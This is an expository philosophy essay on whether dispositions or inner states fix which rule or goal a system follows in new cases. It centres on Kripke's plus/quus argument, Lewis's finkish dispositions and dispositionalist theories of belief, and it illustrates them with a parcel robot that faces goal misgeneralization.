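# Do dispositions or inner mental states fix what a system will do in novel cases?

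## What the question asks

A person or a machine has faced only finitely many situations, and its behaviour in them fits many rules that would give different results in new cases. Philosophers of mind and language ask what, if anything, makes it true that someone is following one rule, or pursuing one goal, rather than another that fits the same behaviour equally well. Some answer that dispositions do, meaning what the person or machine would do in circumstances that may never arise. Others appeal to inner states that represent the rule or goal. Engineers who train artificial neural networks face the same problem, since they choose the examples a network learns from and then use it in situations that were not among them.

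Suppose a robot is trained to deliver parcels inside a building. In training, the correct door was always both red and the nearest, and the robot learned to deliver every parcel correctly. Now the nearest door is blue, and the red door is further down the corridor. The rules "take the parcel to the red door" and "take the parcel to the nearest door" both fit everything the robot has done so far, but they would now send it to different doors.

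*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a paper on agents in simulated environments, describes a level as "non-distinguishing" if the intended goal and its rival call for the same behaviour, and "distinguishing" if they don't. All of the parcel robot's training was non-distinguishing. Philosophers raised the same difficulty decades earlier. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, discusses a case that the philosopher Israel Scheffler described in 1963, in which a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. The crouching fits the goal of catching a mouse, but also the goal of catching a bird. Saul Kripke's 1982 version concerns arithmetic. A person's past sums may fit both "plus" and "quus", an invented function that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise.

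### Cause, content and prediction

Suppose the robot rolls to the blue door. One question is what caused the movement. Another is what determines whether the robot's goal was "red door" or "nearest door", and therefore whether stopping at the blue door was a mistake or a success. A third is what evidence, gathered the day before, would have let an observer predict the movement. People easily confuse these questions of cause, content and prediction because in everyday life one piece of knowledge tends to answer all three. Someone who knows that a colleague wants coffee can explain the colleague's walk to the kitchen, could have predicted it, and can tell that the trip has failed if the coffee tin is empty.

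If a network is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, its calculation completely explains the robot's movement, given working motors and a clear floor. The network combines the grid of numbers in the camera image with its weights, which are numbers set by training, and sends the result to the motors. But an engineer with the whole calculation on paper would not find "success" or "mistake" anywhere in it. The steps are the same whether the robot was trying to reach the nearest door and succeeded, or was trying to reach the red door and failed. This causal explanation doesn't settle which description is correct, though some further fact about the calculation, the robot's history or its makers might.

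A goal adds a standard for actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes actions as according with a rule or an intention. Continuing the series 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 with 12 accords with the rule "add 2", but continuing it with 13 does not. Going to the theatre accords with an intention to see a play there, but staying at home to grade exams does not. A rule or goal thus sorts possible actions, including ones nobody has yet performed, into those that meet it and those that don't. Kripke held that the relation between an intention and later action is "normative, not descriptive", because it concerns what a person should do to keep to the intention, which is not always what they do. Many philosophers doubt that there is any "should" here beyond the sorting, though most of them accept the sorting itself.

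The question of content is also separate from the question of what anyone can find out. Kripke's imagined sceptic grants a person faultless access to every fact about their own mind and past behaviour, and then asks which of those facts amounts to meaning "plus". Prediction is about finding out, and it can succeed without any answer about content. An observer with a copy of the network could feed it today's camera image and read off the movement without considering goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of predicting what a person will do. The first uses physical law, for example to predict the arc of a diver's fall. The second uses knowledge of what the parts of a body are for, for example to predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. Only the third attributes beliefs and desires to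 the person, and predicts that they will act rationally on them.

An observer can predict a system's behaviour well while being wrong about its goal. Tugby discusses a bird of prey that consistently misses its target and generally wounds its prey without killing it. An observer who thought the bird aimed to wound would predict its strikes very well. In the example, the bird's real goal is assumed to be killing, and a philosopher who takes goals to be patterns of behaviour may reject that assumption. But anyone who finds the assumption intelligible already distinguishes what the bird's goal is from what goal would predict its strikes.

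### Goals, policies and internals

All sides can agree that a goal is a state of affairs that a system's activity is directed at, so that bringing it about counts as success. More exact definitions tend to take sides. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines desires as representations of a target state, or as rankings of such states, and so assumes from the start that desires are inner states. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, take up the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition, which requires no inner representation. On his definition, someone desires a thing if they are disposed towards actions that would tend to produce it if their beliefs were true.

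Content is what a thought, goal or word is about. It determines when a thought is true, when a system has reached its goal, and when a speaker has applied a word correctly. In *Mental Representation*, Martínez (2025) distinguishes content that informs from "imperative" content, whose function is to get its recipient to bring something about. Goals have imperative content. So if the parcel ends up at the wrong door, the world has failed to match the robot's goal, but the robot need not have represented anything falsely. Martínez also separates whether an inner state represents anything from what it represents. Engineers might find a state in the robot that plainly stands for the destination and still disagree about whether it stands for the red door or the nearest one.

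A policy is the complete mapping from situations to a system's actions. For the robot, it is a list that pairs every possible camera image with a movement, and the record of past deliveries is a small part of that list. A novel case is a situation unlike those the system has met; for trained models, researchers also call this out-of-distribution input. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how an agent that learned to fetch a coin from a fixed spot may still navigate well but go to the wrong place once the coin has moved. A network's internals are its weights, which stay the same for every input after training, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output.

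### Dispositions and their failures to show

Something has a disposition if it would respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A fragile glass would break if something struck it, and it is fragile even while it sits safely on the shelf. Its fragility has a causal basis, a property such as its microstructure that, together with the blow, is enough to produce the break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) reports an ongoing dispute over whether every disposition needs a separate basis, with the charge of an electron as a possible exception. A network's dispositions clearly have a separate basis in its weights, and the camera image corresponds to the blow.

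The claim that a thing has a disposition exactly when it would respond if tested is false, or at least needs defence. A carefully packed fragile glass would not break if struck, though it seems as fragile as before. The packing is a mask, which leaves the basis of the fragility alone and blocks the process that leads from blow to break. A fink instead removes the disposition just as the trigger arrives. Lewis (1997), *Finkish Dispositions*, describes a sorcerer who would cast a spell to toughen a fragile glass the moment anything struck it, so the glass would survive the blow. Lewis argues that the glass is still fragile because it is an exact duplicate of other fragile glasses from the same production line, and duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions.

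Lewis repaired the definition by including the basis of the disposition. On his account, a thing is disposed to respond to a trigger if it has some intrinsic property that would join with the trigger to cause the response, provided the trigger came and the thing kept the property long enough. This handles the sorcerer but does less well with the packed glass, which keeps its microstructure throughout and still does not break. Other philosophers, including Choi and Gundersen, defend the original test and say that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without the packing.

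Both kinds of interference could affect the robot. A locked gate in the corridor would mask a disposition to go to the red door. An outside program that loaded different weights the moment a blue door came into view would be a fink. In either case, what the robot does in a test may differ from what it was disposed to do. The case would be harder to judge if the program were part of the robot, because philosophers disagree about whether a thing can contain a fink for its own dispositions.

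Tugby argues that goals have the same problems. Suppose a cat is waiting for a mouse, but if one appeared, the cat's owner would run in with a plate of salmon and the cat would turn to that instead. The cat is waiting for a mouse, yet it is false that it would catch one if one appeared. Adding "unless something gets in the way" does not solve the problem. If getting in the way just means stopping the cat from catching the mouse, the test is empty, and a list of every possible obstacle would never end.

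### What training settles

A network usually starts with weights set more or less at random. Engineers run it on an example and score the output, for instance by whether a parcel reached the right door. The training program then works out, or estimates, whether a slightly larger or smaller value of each weight would have improved the score, and shifts every weight a little in the better direction. It repeats this over many examples, after which the engineers typically fix the weights. Each shift depends on a score for some example, so training constrains the network's outputs only on the examples used. The finished network also gives an output for every other input, but those outputs were never scored during training.

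A toy version of the robot, which gives each door the score *ar* + *bn*, makes the gap exact. The value of *r* is 1 for a red door and 0 for any other, *n* is 1 for the nearest door and 0 for any other, and *a* and *b* are the weights. The robot goes to the door with the highest score. In every training example, the right door has *r* = 1 and *n* = 1, so it scores *a* + *b*, and all the other doors score 0. Training increases *a* + *b*. Under plain gradient descent, the simplest form of the procedure above, each step changes *a* and *b* by the same amount because *r* and *n* are always equal, so the difference between the weights stays the same throughout training.

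Suppose *a* started at 0.1 and *b* at 0.3, and training added 2 to each. The correct door in training then scores 4.4, and the others score 0. Today the red door scores 2.1 and the blue door 2.3. The robot goes to the blue door because *b* happened to start 0.2 higher than *a*. If the starting values had been swapped, the robot would have had the same perfect record in training but would have gone to the red door today.

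Real networks are less evenly balanced than this. Their design and training method favour some ways of extending the examples over others, and engineers can add such biases on purpose, but the biases are not always enough. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, report that models that added almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on collapsed on longer sums. The six remedies they examined often extended the range of good performance but did not remove the collapse. Such a collapse is a loss of skill, whereas the toy robot delivers its parcel to the blue door competently, and it is still undecided whether doing so was right by the robot's own goal.

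### The main views on the robot

The two weights, 2.1 and 2.3, are a complete answer to the question of cause for the toy robot, and they also fix its policy. While its distance sensor works, the robot always goes to the nearest door. If the sensor failed, so that *n* was 0 for every door, it would go to the red one. Is its goal the nearest door, or some blend of nearness and redness, or does it have no goal at all?

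Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, illustrates the main division with the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Representationalists hold that the believer has stored a representation with that content and can retrieve it when relevant. Dispositionalists such as Schwitzgebel hold that it is enough to be disposed to go to the fridge when one wants a beer, to say "yes" when asked if there is any, to be surprised at an empty shelf, and so on, whatever the internal mechanism.

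Dispositionalists hold that the robot has the goal of reaching the nearest door if its dispositions as a whole are those of something that heads for the nearest door. Representationalists hold that its goal depends on whether the inner state that steers it has the content "red door" or "nearest door". Interpretationists hold that the robot has whichever goal belongs to the best overall interpretation of it. They allow that two interpretations may be equally good, in which case there may be no fact about which is correct. On the communal view, the right door is the one that the people who use and correct the robot would accept as right. Non-reductionists hold that if the robot has the goal "red door", no more basic fact makes this so.

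## Kripke's argument that no fact about a person settles which rule they follow

In section 185 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a teacher trains a pupil to write number series on command. The pupil learns to write the natural numbers at the order "+1" and the even numbers at "+2", and passes tests on numbers up to 1000. Then the teacher asks the pupil to continue "+2" beyond 1000, and the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil doesn't understand and insists that this is the same way of continuing as before. Sections 138 to 242 of the book are the main source of the modern debate about rules.

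Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands the order as other people would understand an order to add 2 until they reach 1000, then 4 until they reach 2000, with the step growing by 2 again after every further thousand. Repeating the old examples is useless, because the pupil's version fits all of them. The teacher can say that the right step is the one the teacher meant, but the teacher did not think of writing 1002 after 1000 when giving the order, let alone 100036 after 100034. Perhaps the teacher meant that the pupil should always write the next number but one, and all the particular steps follow from that. Wittgenstein answers that what follows from that sentence is the very thing in dispute, since the pupil could accept the sentence and still write 1004.

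In section 201, Wittgenstein states the result as a paradox: no rule could determine a course of action, because people can make out any course of action to accord with the rule. They could also make it out to conflict with the rule, so there would be neither accord nor conflict. In the same section, he blames the paradox on the mistaken assumption that grasping a rule always means interpreting it. He holds that there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that it shows in what people call obeying the rule, or going against it, in actual cases. He adds later that a person who has run out of justifications can only say "This is simply what I do."

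Wright (2012) separates the question of which rule a person used to follow from the question of what a rule requires in a particular case, given that the person grasps it. The odd pupil raises both questions, since an observer could describe the pupil as following a strange rule or as misapplying the ordinary one. Saul Kripke built his argument on the first question.

### Plus and quus

Kripke's book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) sets out Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", without endorsing it. Suppose a person has only ever added numbers below 57. Everyone has some such limit, because there are infinitely many numbers, and 57 stands in for whatever the limit is. The person now meets "68 + 57" and answers 125. A sceptic proposes that by "+" the person had always meant quus, which Kripke writes as ⊕:

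*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both below 57

*x* ⊕ *y* = 5, otherwise

When both numbers are below 57, plus and quus give the same answer, such as 22 for 12 and 10 or 110 for 55 and 55. For 68 and 57, plus gives 125 but quus gives 5, as it does whenever either number is 57 or more. So if the person meant quus and wants to go on using "+" as before, the right answer to "68 + 57" is 5, not 125.

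The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two ways in which "125" can be correct. It is correct as arithmetic, because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. It is also correct as a reply to the question "68 + 57", provided the person means plus by "+". The sceptic accepts the arithmetic and disputes only that the person means plus.

Kripke calls the sceptic's proposal "absolutely wild", but it contains no contradiction. So if it is false, some fact about the person must make it false. Kripke spends the rest of the argument looking for that fact.

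The sceptic asks what a person meant by "+" in the past because the challenge has to be stated in words, and it is hard to doubt what one's words mean while using them. But every past use was once a present one, so if nothing about the person made "+" mean plus then, nothing about them makes it mean plus now.

### Why perfect memory does not help

Kripke's sceptic grants the person perfect memory and full self-knowledge, and this is essential to the argument. A sceptic about knowledge usually relies on human limits, such as thin evidence or unreliable senses, to conclude that people cannot know something that may well be true. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, points out that Kripke's sceptic does not rely on any of these limits. If a person with access to all the facts still cannot find one that makes "+" mean plus, the person's limitations do not explain the failure.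 Boghossian concludes that the problem concerns what facts exist, and that the conversation with the sceptic is only a way of presenting it. One could drop the sceptic and ask directly how anything comes to have conditions under which it is correct.

Most commentators agree, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the philosopher Hannah Ginsborg as a dissenter. The step from "nobody could cite the fact" to "there is no such fact" also assumes that someone who knew the right fact could recognise it as the one that settles the meaning.

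Kripke's problem is therefore different from David Hume's eighteenth-century problem of induction. Hume asked what entitles anyone to expect that bread, which has nourished people so far, will nourish them tomorrow. Either it will or it won't, and anyone can find out by waiting a day. But waiting can't settle whether a person meant plus or quus. If the person answers the next large sum in the ordinary way, the sceptic can say that they have made another mistake or started to mean something new.

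Nelson Goodman's twentieth-century "grue" puzzle is closer to Kripke's argument. An object is grue if it is green before some specified time and blue after it. Every emerald examined before that time fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two claims lead to conflicting predictions about later emeralds. Goodman asked which prediction the evidence supports, and took the meanings of both words for granted. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that a speaker meant green by "green" and not grue. Even a complete account of when evidence supports a prediction would not answer the sceptic's question.

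Kripke acknowledged these debts. *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* finds it strange that he called the problem the most radical and original in the history of scepticism while also comparing it to the work of Hume, Goodman, W. V. Quine and perhaps George Berkeley. This is less strange than it seems, because Kripke took the bent hypothesis from older puzzles and applied it to meaning itself, which those puzzles had relied on.

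### Two conditions on an answer

Kripke requires two things of any fact that someone offers in reply. First, the fact must make it true that the person means plus and not quus, so it must single out 4 as the correct response to "2 + 2", 110 to "55 + 55", 125 to "68 + 57", and so on for every pair of numbers, including pairs too long for anyone to write down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the extensionality condition, after a word's extension, the set of things to which it correctly applies. The condition also holds outside arithmetic. If someone means horse by "horse", the word is correct of horses on distant planets that the speaker will never see, and incorrect of the cows there. Few philosophers object to this condition, since a word that was never correctly or incorrectly applied would have no meaning.

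Kripke also requires the fact to show, "in some sense", why the person is justified in answering "125". The fact must somehow contain directions for each new case, or the answer is an unjustified guess. Philosophers call this the normativity condition, and they disagree about what it requires.

Many commentators take Kripke to mean that anyone who means plus by "+" has an obligation to answer "125", whatever else they want. An opponent can then answer the argument by denying that meaning imposes any such obligation, and philosophers such as Anandi Hattiangadi and Kathrin Glüer deny this. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke told a 2021 seminar that he had only a hypothetical "ought" in mind. This "ought" presumably applies to people who want to use "+" as they have meant it, and it is much harder to deny.

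Boghossian takes the condition to require even less. On his account, it reflects the fact that meaningful expressions have conditions of correct use, and it requires that we be able to read a word's correct use off whatever fact is supposed to give the word its meaning. This adds little to the extensionality condition. He rejects Colin McGinn's view that the condition is about meaning now what one meant before. He objects that any theory that assigns a meaning to each word at each moment would satisfy that condition, however crazy the assignments, since one could always compare the word's meanings at two moments.

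Other philosophers emphasize guidance. A person with a vocal tic who happened to blurt out "125" would give the right answer, but nothing they understood would have led them to it. Reiland (2024), in *Rule‐Following II*, holds that a word's meaning must guide the speaker in using it and make that use rational from the speaker's point of view. Martin Kusch adds that speakers must be able to refer to the state that guides them when they justify their answers. Crispin Wright's constraint concerns self-knowledge. He holds that an acceptable answer must explain how people can usually say what they mean at once and without inference, even though meaning something has no distinctive feel and has to fit what they will say and do in situations they have not yet considered. Boghossian thinks the argument does not need any such constraint.

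A demanding version of the condition makes candidates easy to eliminate, but an opponent can reject it as too demanding. Boghossian's version is the hardest to reject, so failing it is a serious problem for a candidate.

### The facts that Kripke rejects

The argument works by elimination, so its strength depends on how complete its list of candidates is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts at least ten in Kripke's book. Kripke rejects the person's dispositions to answer, the workings of a machine that embodies addition, and the greater simplicity of plus, each for a different reason. The remaining candidates are facts about what the person has done and what is in their mind.

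A person's past use of "plus" doesn't settle which rule they follow, because the sceptic designed quus to agree with every sum the person has done. If the person had done more sums, the sceptic would have chosen a number higher than 57.

Kripke's sceptic can also reinterpret a general method for adding. Someone might object that people learn addition as a general method, not as a list of sums, and apply it to new numbers. Kripke describes such a method as "engraved on my mind as on a slate". His example is to count out one heap of marbles, count out another, push them together and count the result. That gives 125 for 68 and 57, as long as "count" means count. But the person has only ever counted small heaps too, so the sceptic can say that "count" meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 if the heap was made by joining two heaps, one of which has 57 or more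 items. If the person explains "count" with a further rule, the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule, because every explanation consists of more signs whose meaning is also in question.

This is the regress of interpretations, which goes back to the *Philosophical Investigations*, where Wittgenstein says that an interpretation "hangs in the air" along with whatever it interprets. The regress shows that understanding cannot always depend on a further explanation. Wittgenstein drew the same conclusion when he looked for a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation. Methods can still be useful, since someone who already understands "count" can learn addition from the marbles.

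A mental picture doesn't settle which rule a person follows any more than a sentence does. Wittgenstein describes someone who imagines a drawing of a cube when they hear the word "cube", then points to a triangular prism and calls it a cube. The drawing fits the prism under some method of projection, although it seems to rule the prism out. If the person also imagines the method of projection, as lines running between two cubes, the lines become part of a larger picture that they could also apply in different ways. Wittgenstein allows that a picture suggests a use. People expect a cube drawing to go with cubes because people generally use such drawings that way, and this expectation isn't a feature of the drawing.

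Kripke argues against the proposal that meaning plus has a special feel, which a person knows as directly as a headache. He doubts that introspection finds any such feeling, and argues that even if it did, the feeling "would not tell me what to do in new cases". A headache has no bearing on the sum of 68 and 57, and it's hard to see how a subtler sensation could. Reiland replies that this objection concerns guidance, so it does little to undermine the view that consciousness fixes what a thought is about. That view requires consciousness to connect the thinker with tables, for example, but not to guide the thinker. Its defenders still need to explain how the connection extends to tables that nobody has seen.

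Someone might instead say that meaning plus is a state in its own right, which is neither a feeling nor a disposition and does not reduce to anything else. Kripke finds this move desperate because it leaves the state mysterious. People are supposed to know that they are in it, though it has no feel by which they could recognise it. It must also determine the answers to infinitely many sums, though it is a state of a finite mind. These objections fall short of refuting the proposal, since a state can exist even if no one can explain it. This is the weakest of Kripke's eliminations. Boghossian defends a view of this kind, and Kripke remarks that Wittgenstein might accept the proposal if it were taken "in an appropriate way".

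The last candidate comes from the nineteenth-century logician Gottlob Frege, who held that words express senses, abstract objects that exist independently of any mind and that different people can grasp. The sense of "plus" determines the whole addition function, including its infinitely many cases. But another sense determines quus, and something about the person must make it true that they have grasped one and not the other. Frege's theory gives a good account of what people grasp, but it doesn't explain what grasping it consists in. Whatever is in a person's mind when they grasp a sense is as finite, and as open to reinterpretation, as the picture of the cube.

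Having ruled out every candidate on the list, the sceptic concludes that "the entire idea of meaning vanishes into thin air". Kripke calls this conclusion "insane and intolerable", and offers a response that accepts the argument and appeals to a community of speakers. On George Wilson's reading, Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about a speaker, of the kind the sceptic was looking for, constitutes their meaning something by a word, but rejects the more radical claim that nobody ever means anything.

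### From words to thoughts and goals

The sceptic's argument applies to intentions as well as signs. One could reply that "+" meant plus because the person intended to add. But an intention to add covers infinitely many sums, just as the sign does, so the sceptic can ask what made it an intention to add rather than to "quadd".

Boghossian argued in 1990, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that the sceptical arguments rely only on features of content, not on facts about the things that have it. The argument about "+" did not depend on its being a mark that people write on paper. The sceptical argument should therefore apply to anything with content, including beliefs, intentions and desires. In 1989 he had been slightly more cautious. He thought then that the sceptic needed some inner state or event to carry a thought's content, though the carrier did not have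 to be structured like a sentence.

McGinn had argued that normativity does not extend from words to concepts. A speaker can misuse a word by unknowingly giving it a meaning other than the one they intended. But someone who "uses a concept" with a different content, McGinn said, is using another concept and has not misused the old one. Boghossian replies that this relies on McGinn's reading of normativity as consistency over time. For Boghossian, correctness is a relation between what a symbol means at a time and how the thinker applies it at that time. A thinker who applies an inner symbol that means green to something blue applies it incorrectly, whether or not its meaning has ever changed.

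Boghossian also explains why rules cannot be the source of all content. A chess player who castles according to the rules has to see where the pieces are and know whether the rules allow castling from that position. Following a rule on purpose therefore requires beliefs and intentions, which already have content. If that content came from other rules the player was following on purpose, following those rules would require more beliefs and intentions, and so on without end.

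Reiland agrees that there is a sceptical question about thought, but denies that an answer must meet the same conditions as an answer about words. People speak intentionally, so it makes sense to ask what guides them. The mind's most basic acts of representing things cannot all be intentional, because intentional action already requires representation. Reiland's example is Kripke's invented word "tabair", which covers chairs at the foot of the Eiffel Tower and tables everywhere else. We can reasonably ask what makes a thought about tables rather than tabairs, but the answer need not be something the thinker could consult for guidance. If Reiland is right, some candidates that fail as accounts of what words mean may still succeed as accounts of what thoughts and goals are about. They must still fully meet the extensionality condition, which was enough by itself to rule out past use and the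 picture of the cube.

The same is true of the parcel robot. Its log of deliveries fits "red door" and "nearest door" equally well, as the sums fit plus and quus. Suppose its engineers also find a variable in its memory that someone has named RED and that is active whenever the robot picks a door. The name doesn't settle what the variable stands for, just as the words on Kripke's slate don't settle their own meaning. Every door at which the variable has been active was both red and the nearest, so something else has to make it stand for redness. We needn't suppose that the robot has a point of view from which its choices are rational, so the demand for guidance hardly applies to it. But the engineers still need a fact that makes one door the right one by the robot's own goal when the nearest door is blue. An obvious place to look is what the robot would do at doors it has never encountered,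 which the log doesn't record.

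## The view that dispositions settle it

Even if nobody ever puts a blue door in the robot's way, it may already be true that the robot would stop at one. Facts of this kind easily answer the first form of Kripke's puzzle. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird (2007) imagine two people, Don and Van, who have only ever added numbers below 57 and have always given the same answers as each other. Asked for 68 plus 57, Don would answer 125 and Van would answer 5. The natural conclusion is that Don meant plus all along and Van meant quus. The sceptic then needs a stranger function than quus to continue the argument, and Kripke supplies one.

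### Beliefs and desires as tendencies

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that words like "believe" name hidden events behind a person's behaviour. On his account, to believe that the ice is thin is simply to be prone to do things like skate warily, warn other skaters, agree when people call it thin, and shudder at the thought of falling through. Ryle thought that most mental tendencies show themselves in countless ways, unlike brittleness, which shows itself in little except breaking. He remarked that Jane Austen had to put the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* in many situations to convey her particular kind of pride.

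In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker pairs his definition of desire, which needs no inner representation, with a definition of belief. Someone believes a thing if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires if that thing and their other beliefs were true. Since belief and desire are each defined in terms of the other, one action can fit several combinations of the two. A robot that rolls to the blue door may want the nearest door, or it may want a red door and mistake the blue one for red. Stalnaker saw this difficulty and added a causal condition, that a belief's content depends partly on what would produce the belief if everything were working well. If the robot's camera reliably distinguishes red from blue, the claim that it mistook the door's color is hard to defend.

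Schwitzgebel's account treats feelings and thoughts as equal to actions. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he writes that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as people expect a believer to. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge is disposed to feel surprise at an empty shelf and to conclude that there is beer in the house. These dispositions hold other things being equal, so a person who conceals a belief under threat still has it. Someone who sincerely says that all races are intellectually equal must also live that way to count as believing it.

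Schwitzgebel's main argument is a thought experiment about space aliens whose inner workings nobody knows. One of them, Alpha-1, acts, feels and thinks just like a person who believes there is beer in the fridge. Schwitzgebel holds that this is enough for Alpha-1 to have that belief, whatever its inner workings. Representationalists such as Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum disagree. A common objection uses the example of a machine that gets all its behaviour from an enormous lookup table. Such a machine would not automatically pass Schwitzgebel's test, because he counts experience and thought, as well as behaviour, as part of the "surface" that matters.

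The account also handles vague cases well. A reader of Schwitzgebel's essay asked about the belief "I am a loser", which has no characteristic action. Schwitzgebel replied that this belief is like a personality trait, which people fit to some degree, for instance by having low ambitions or thinking they deserve insults. It would be odd to insist that such a person must either have the sentence stored in their mind or not.

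### Dispositions without content

Schwitzgebel's list includes being ready to conclude that there is beer in the house, which is a disposition to have a thought with a particular content. An account of what belief is can reasonably mention this disposition, but doing so does not answer Kripke's sceptic, who will ask what makes the conclusion about beer. One can therefore be a dispositionalist about what it takes to have a belief without having a view about what gives beliefs their content.

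The more ambitious reductive thesis holds that dispositions fix content, and that we can describe the relevant dispositions without words such as "means", "intends" or "about". The simplest version is that a person means plus by "+" if, for any two numbers, they are disposed to answer a question about "+" with the sum. Paul Horwich has developed a theory of this kind at length, though he rejects the simplest version.

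Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, distinguishes stronger and weaker versions of the thesis. On the strongest, "she means plus" is synonymous with a statement about dispositions. On a weaker one, meaning plus is the same property as having some disposition, but people might have to discover this, as they discovered that water is H₂O. On the weakest, there can be no difference in meaning without some difference in dispositions, a relation philosophers call supervenience. Supervenience doesn't require that statements about meaning be translatable into statements about dispositions, or that dispositions explain meaning, so an argument that refutes the stronger versions may not refute this one.

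### Finitude, error and normativity

Kripke raises three problems for the reductive thesis. The finitude problem begins from the fact that some numbers are too long for a person to take in. Asked to add two of them, the person would shrug, or die of old age before the questioner had finished. Boghossian calls such numbers inaccessible. Kripke's sceptic can now propose a function, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls skaddition and writes as *:

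*x* \* *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are small enough for the person to have any disposition to add them

*x* \* *y* = 5, otherwise

Don's dispositions ruled out quus, but they cannot rule out skaddition, because he has no disposition to answer in any case where skaddition and addition differ. A better notation for large numbers would only raise the limit on the numbers he can handle. The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument* quotes Boghossian's 1989 observation that nobody has a disposition to call a horse "horse" if it lived too long ago or too far away for them to encounter it. This raises the question of what makes the word mean horse rather than nearby horse.

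The error problem arises even for sums that people can do. Suppose that Smith always forgets to carry. In 19 + 19, the right-hand column comes to 18, so Smith writes 8, forgets the 1, adds the left-hand column to get 2, and answers 28. Smith gets 12 + 13 right because it needs no carrying. We want to say that Smith means plus but makes mistakes. But if we read Smith's meaning off Smith's dispositions, Smith means a function that adds each column and discards whatever should carry over. That function gives 28 for 19 and 19, so Smith's answer is correct. The simple theory therefore treats anyone who consistently makes the same error as following a different rule correctly.

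Kripke considers appealing to how Smith would respond to correction, but points out that some people are unteachable. He also asks what counts as correction. If it means replacing wrong answers with right ones, the theory assumes what it is supposed to explain. If it means any pressure from other people, a suggestible person could be talked out of right answers as easily as wrong ones.

The normativity problem is that dispositions concern what a person would do, while meaning concerns what they should do to accord with it. A dispositionalist can say that someone who means plus will answer 125, but Kripke wants a fact that explains why they should answer 125 to keep to what they meant. He held that almost all objections to the dispositional account reduce to this one.

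Boghossian doubts that meaning is normative in any strict sense, and argues that even if the concept of meaning were normative, the fact behind it might still be a disposition. Similarly, a utilitarian can hold that an act is good because it promotes the greatest happiness without holding that "good" and "promotes the greatest happiness" are the same concept. Handfield and Bird suggest that, once questions of justification are put aside, normativity and error are aspects of the same problem, since a person could never break a rule that always matched their dispositions.

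Andrea Guardo tries to strengthen the normativity argument in *The Argument from Normativity against Dispositional Analyses of Meaning*. He argues that whatever fixes the correct use of a sentence must be able to motivate a speaker to use it, and that speakers know their motives without inference. But nobody knows without inference how they would have answered questions that never came up, so unexercised dispositions cannot fix correct use. The argument depends mostly on the premise about motivation, which Guardo defends as part of what it is to follow a rule. That premise is much less plausible for the mind's basic representations, which on Reiland's view do not have to guide anyone.

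Boghossian prefers an argument about explanation. The fact that a person means plus by "+" helps explain why they are disposed to answer 125, but nothing can explain itself, so the meaning cannot be the disposition. This argument is less decisive than it looks, because a general disposition to give sums might explain the narrower disposition to answer this question with 125, much as a glass's fragility seems to explain why it would break if struck by this particular hammer. Boghossian accepts that neither this argument nor the one from error threatens bare supervenience. Only the argument from finitude does, so he gives it most of his attention.

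### Would a glass have the same problem?

Simon Blackburn replied in 1984 that ordinary dispositions are infinite too. There are infinitely many places, times and angles at which something could strike a glass. We can say that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on the star Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there. Blackburn suggests that, similarly, the right answer to a sum too long for a person to finish is the one they would reach by repeating, enough times, procedures they are already disposed to use.

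The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that using a procedure already means following a rule. Blackburn is entitled only to the person's pattern of answers, and that pattern fits skaddition equally well. Boghossian objects to the comparison with the glass. We can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri with the same structure it has here, and it would still break. To imagine a person answering the impossible sum, we have to change the person, perhaps by giving them a brain the size of the universe. With that brain, the person might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say that they therefore have the potential to be world champion now. The answers of a being with such a brain are no evidence of this person's dispositions.

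Kripke makes a related point about the phrase "under ideal conditions". If the conditions are physical, such as extra brain matter and a longer life, nobody knows what the person would do. They might go mad or start to follow a quus-like rule. If the conditions include the means to carry out one's intentions, the person would certainly give the sum, but only because the theory has assumed that they intended to add. Boghossian accepts that there might be physical conditions under which a person would give every sum, even if no one can now say what they are. But his objection to the enlarged brain would still apply if we knew that a person with such a brain would add perfectly.

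Horwich rejects Kripke's demand that we be able to work out from a speaker's dispositions which things a word correctly applies to. According to *A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument*, Horwich thinks this demand would make sense only if a word's being true of something were a substantial relation with a nature of its own, which he denies. In his view, once we know that "dog" means dog, it follows trivially that "dog" is true of dogs. A theory of meaning must identify the disposition that constitutes meaning dog, but it need not derive the set of all dogs from that disposition. Horwich is right that the demand is unreasonable, but if someone who meant skaddition would have all the same dispositions as someone who meant plus, it is hard to see why those dispositions should constitute one meaning rather than the other.

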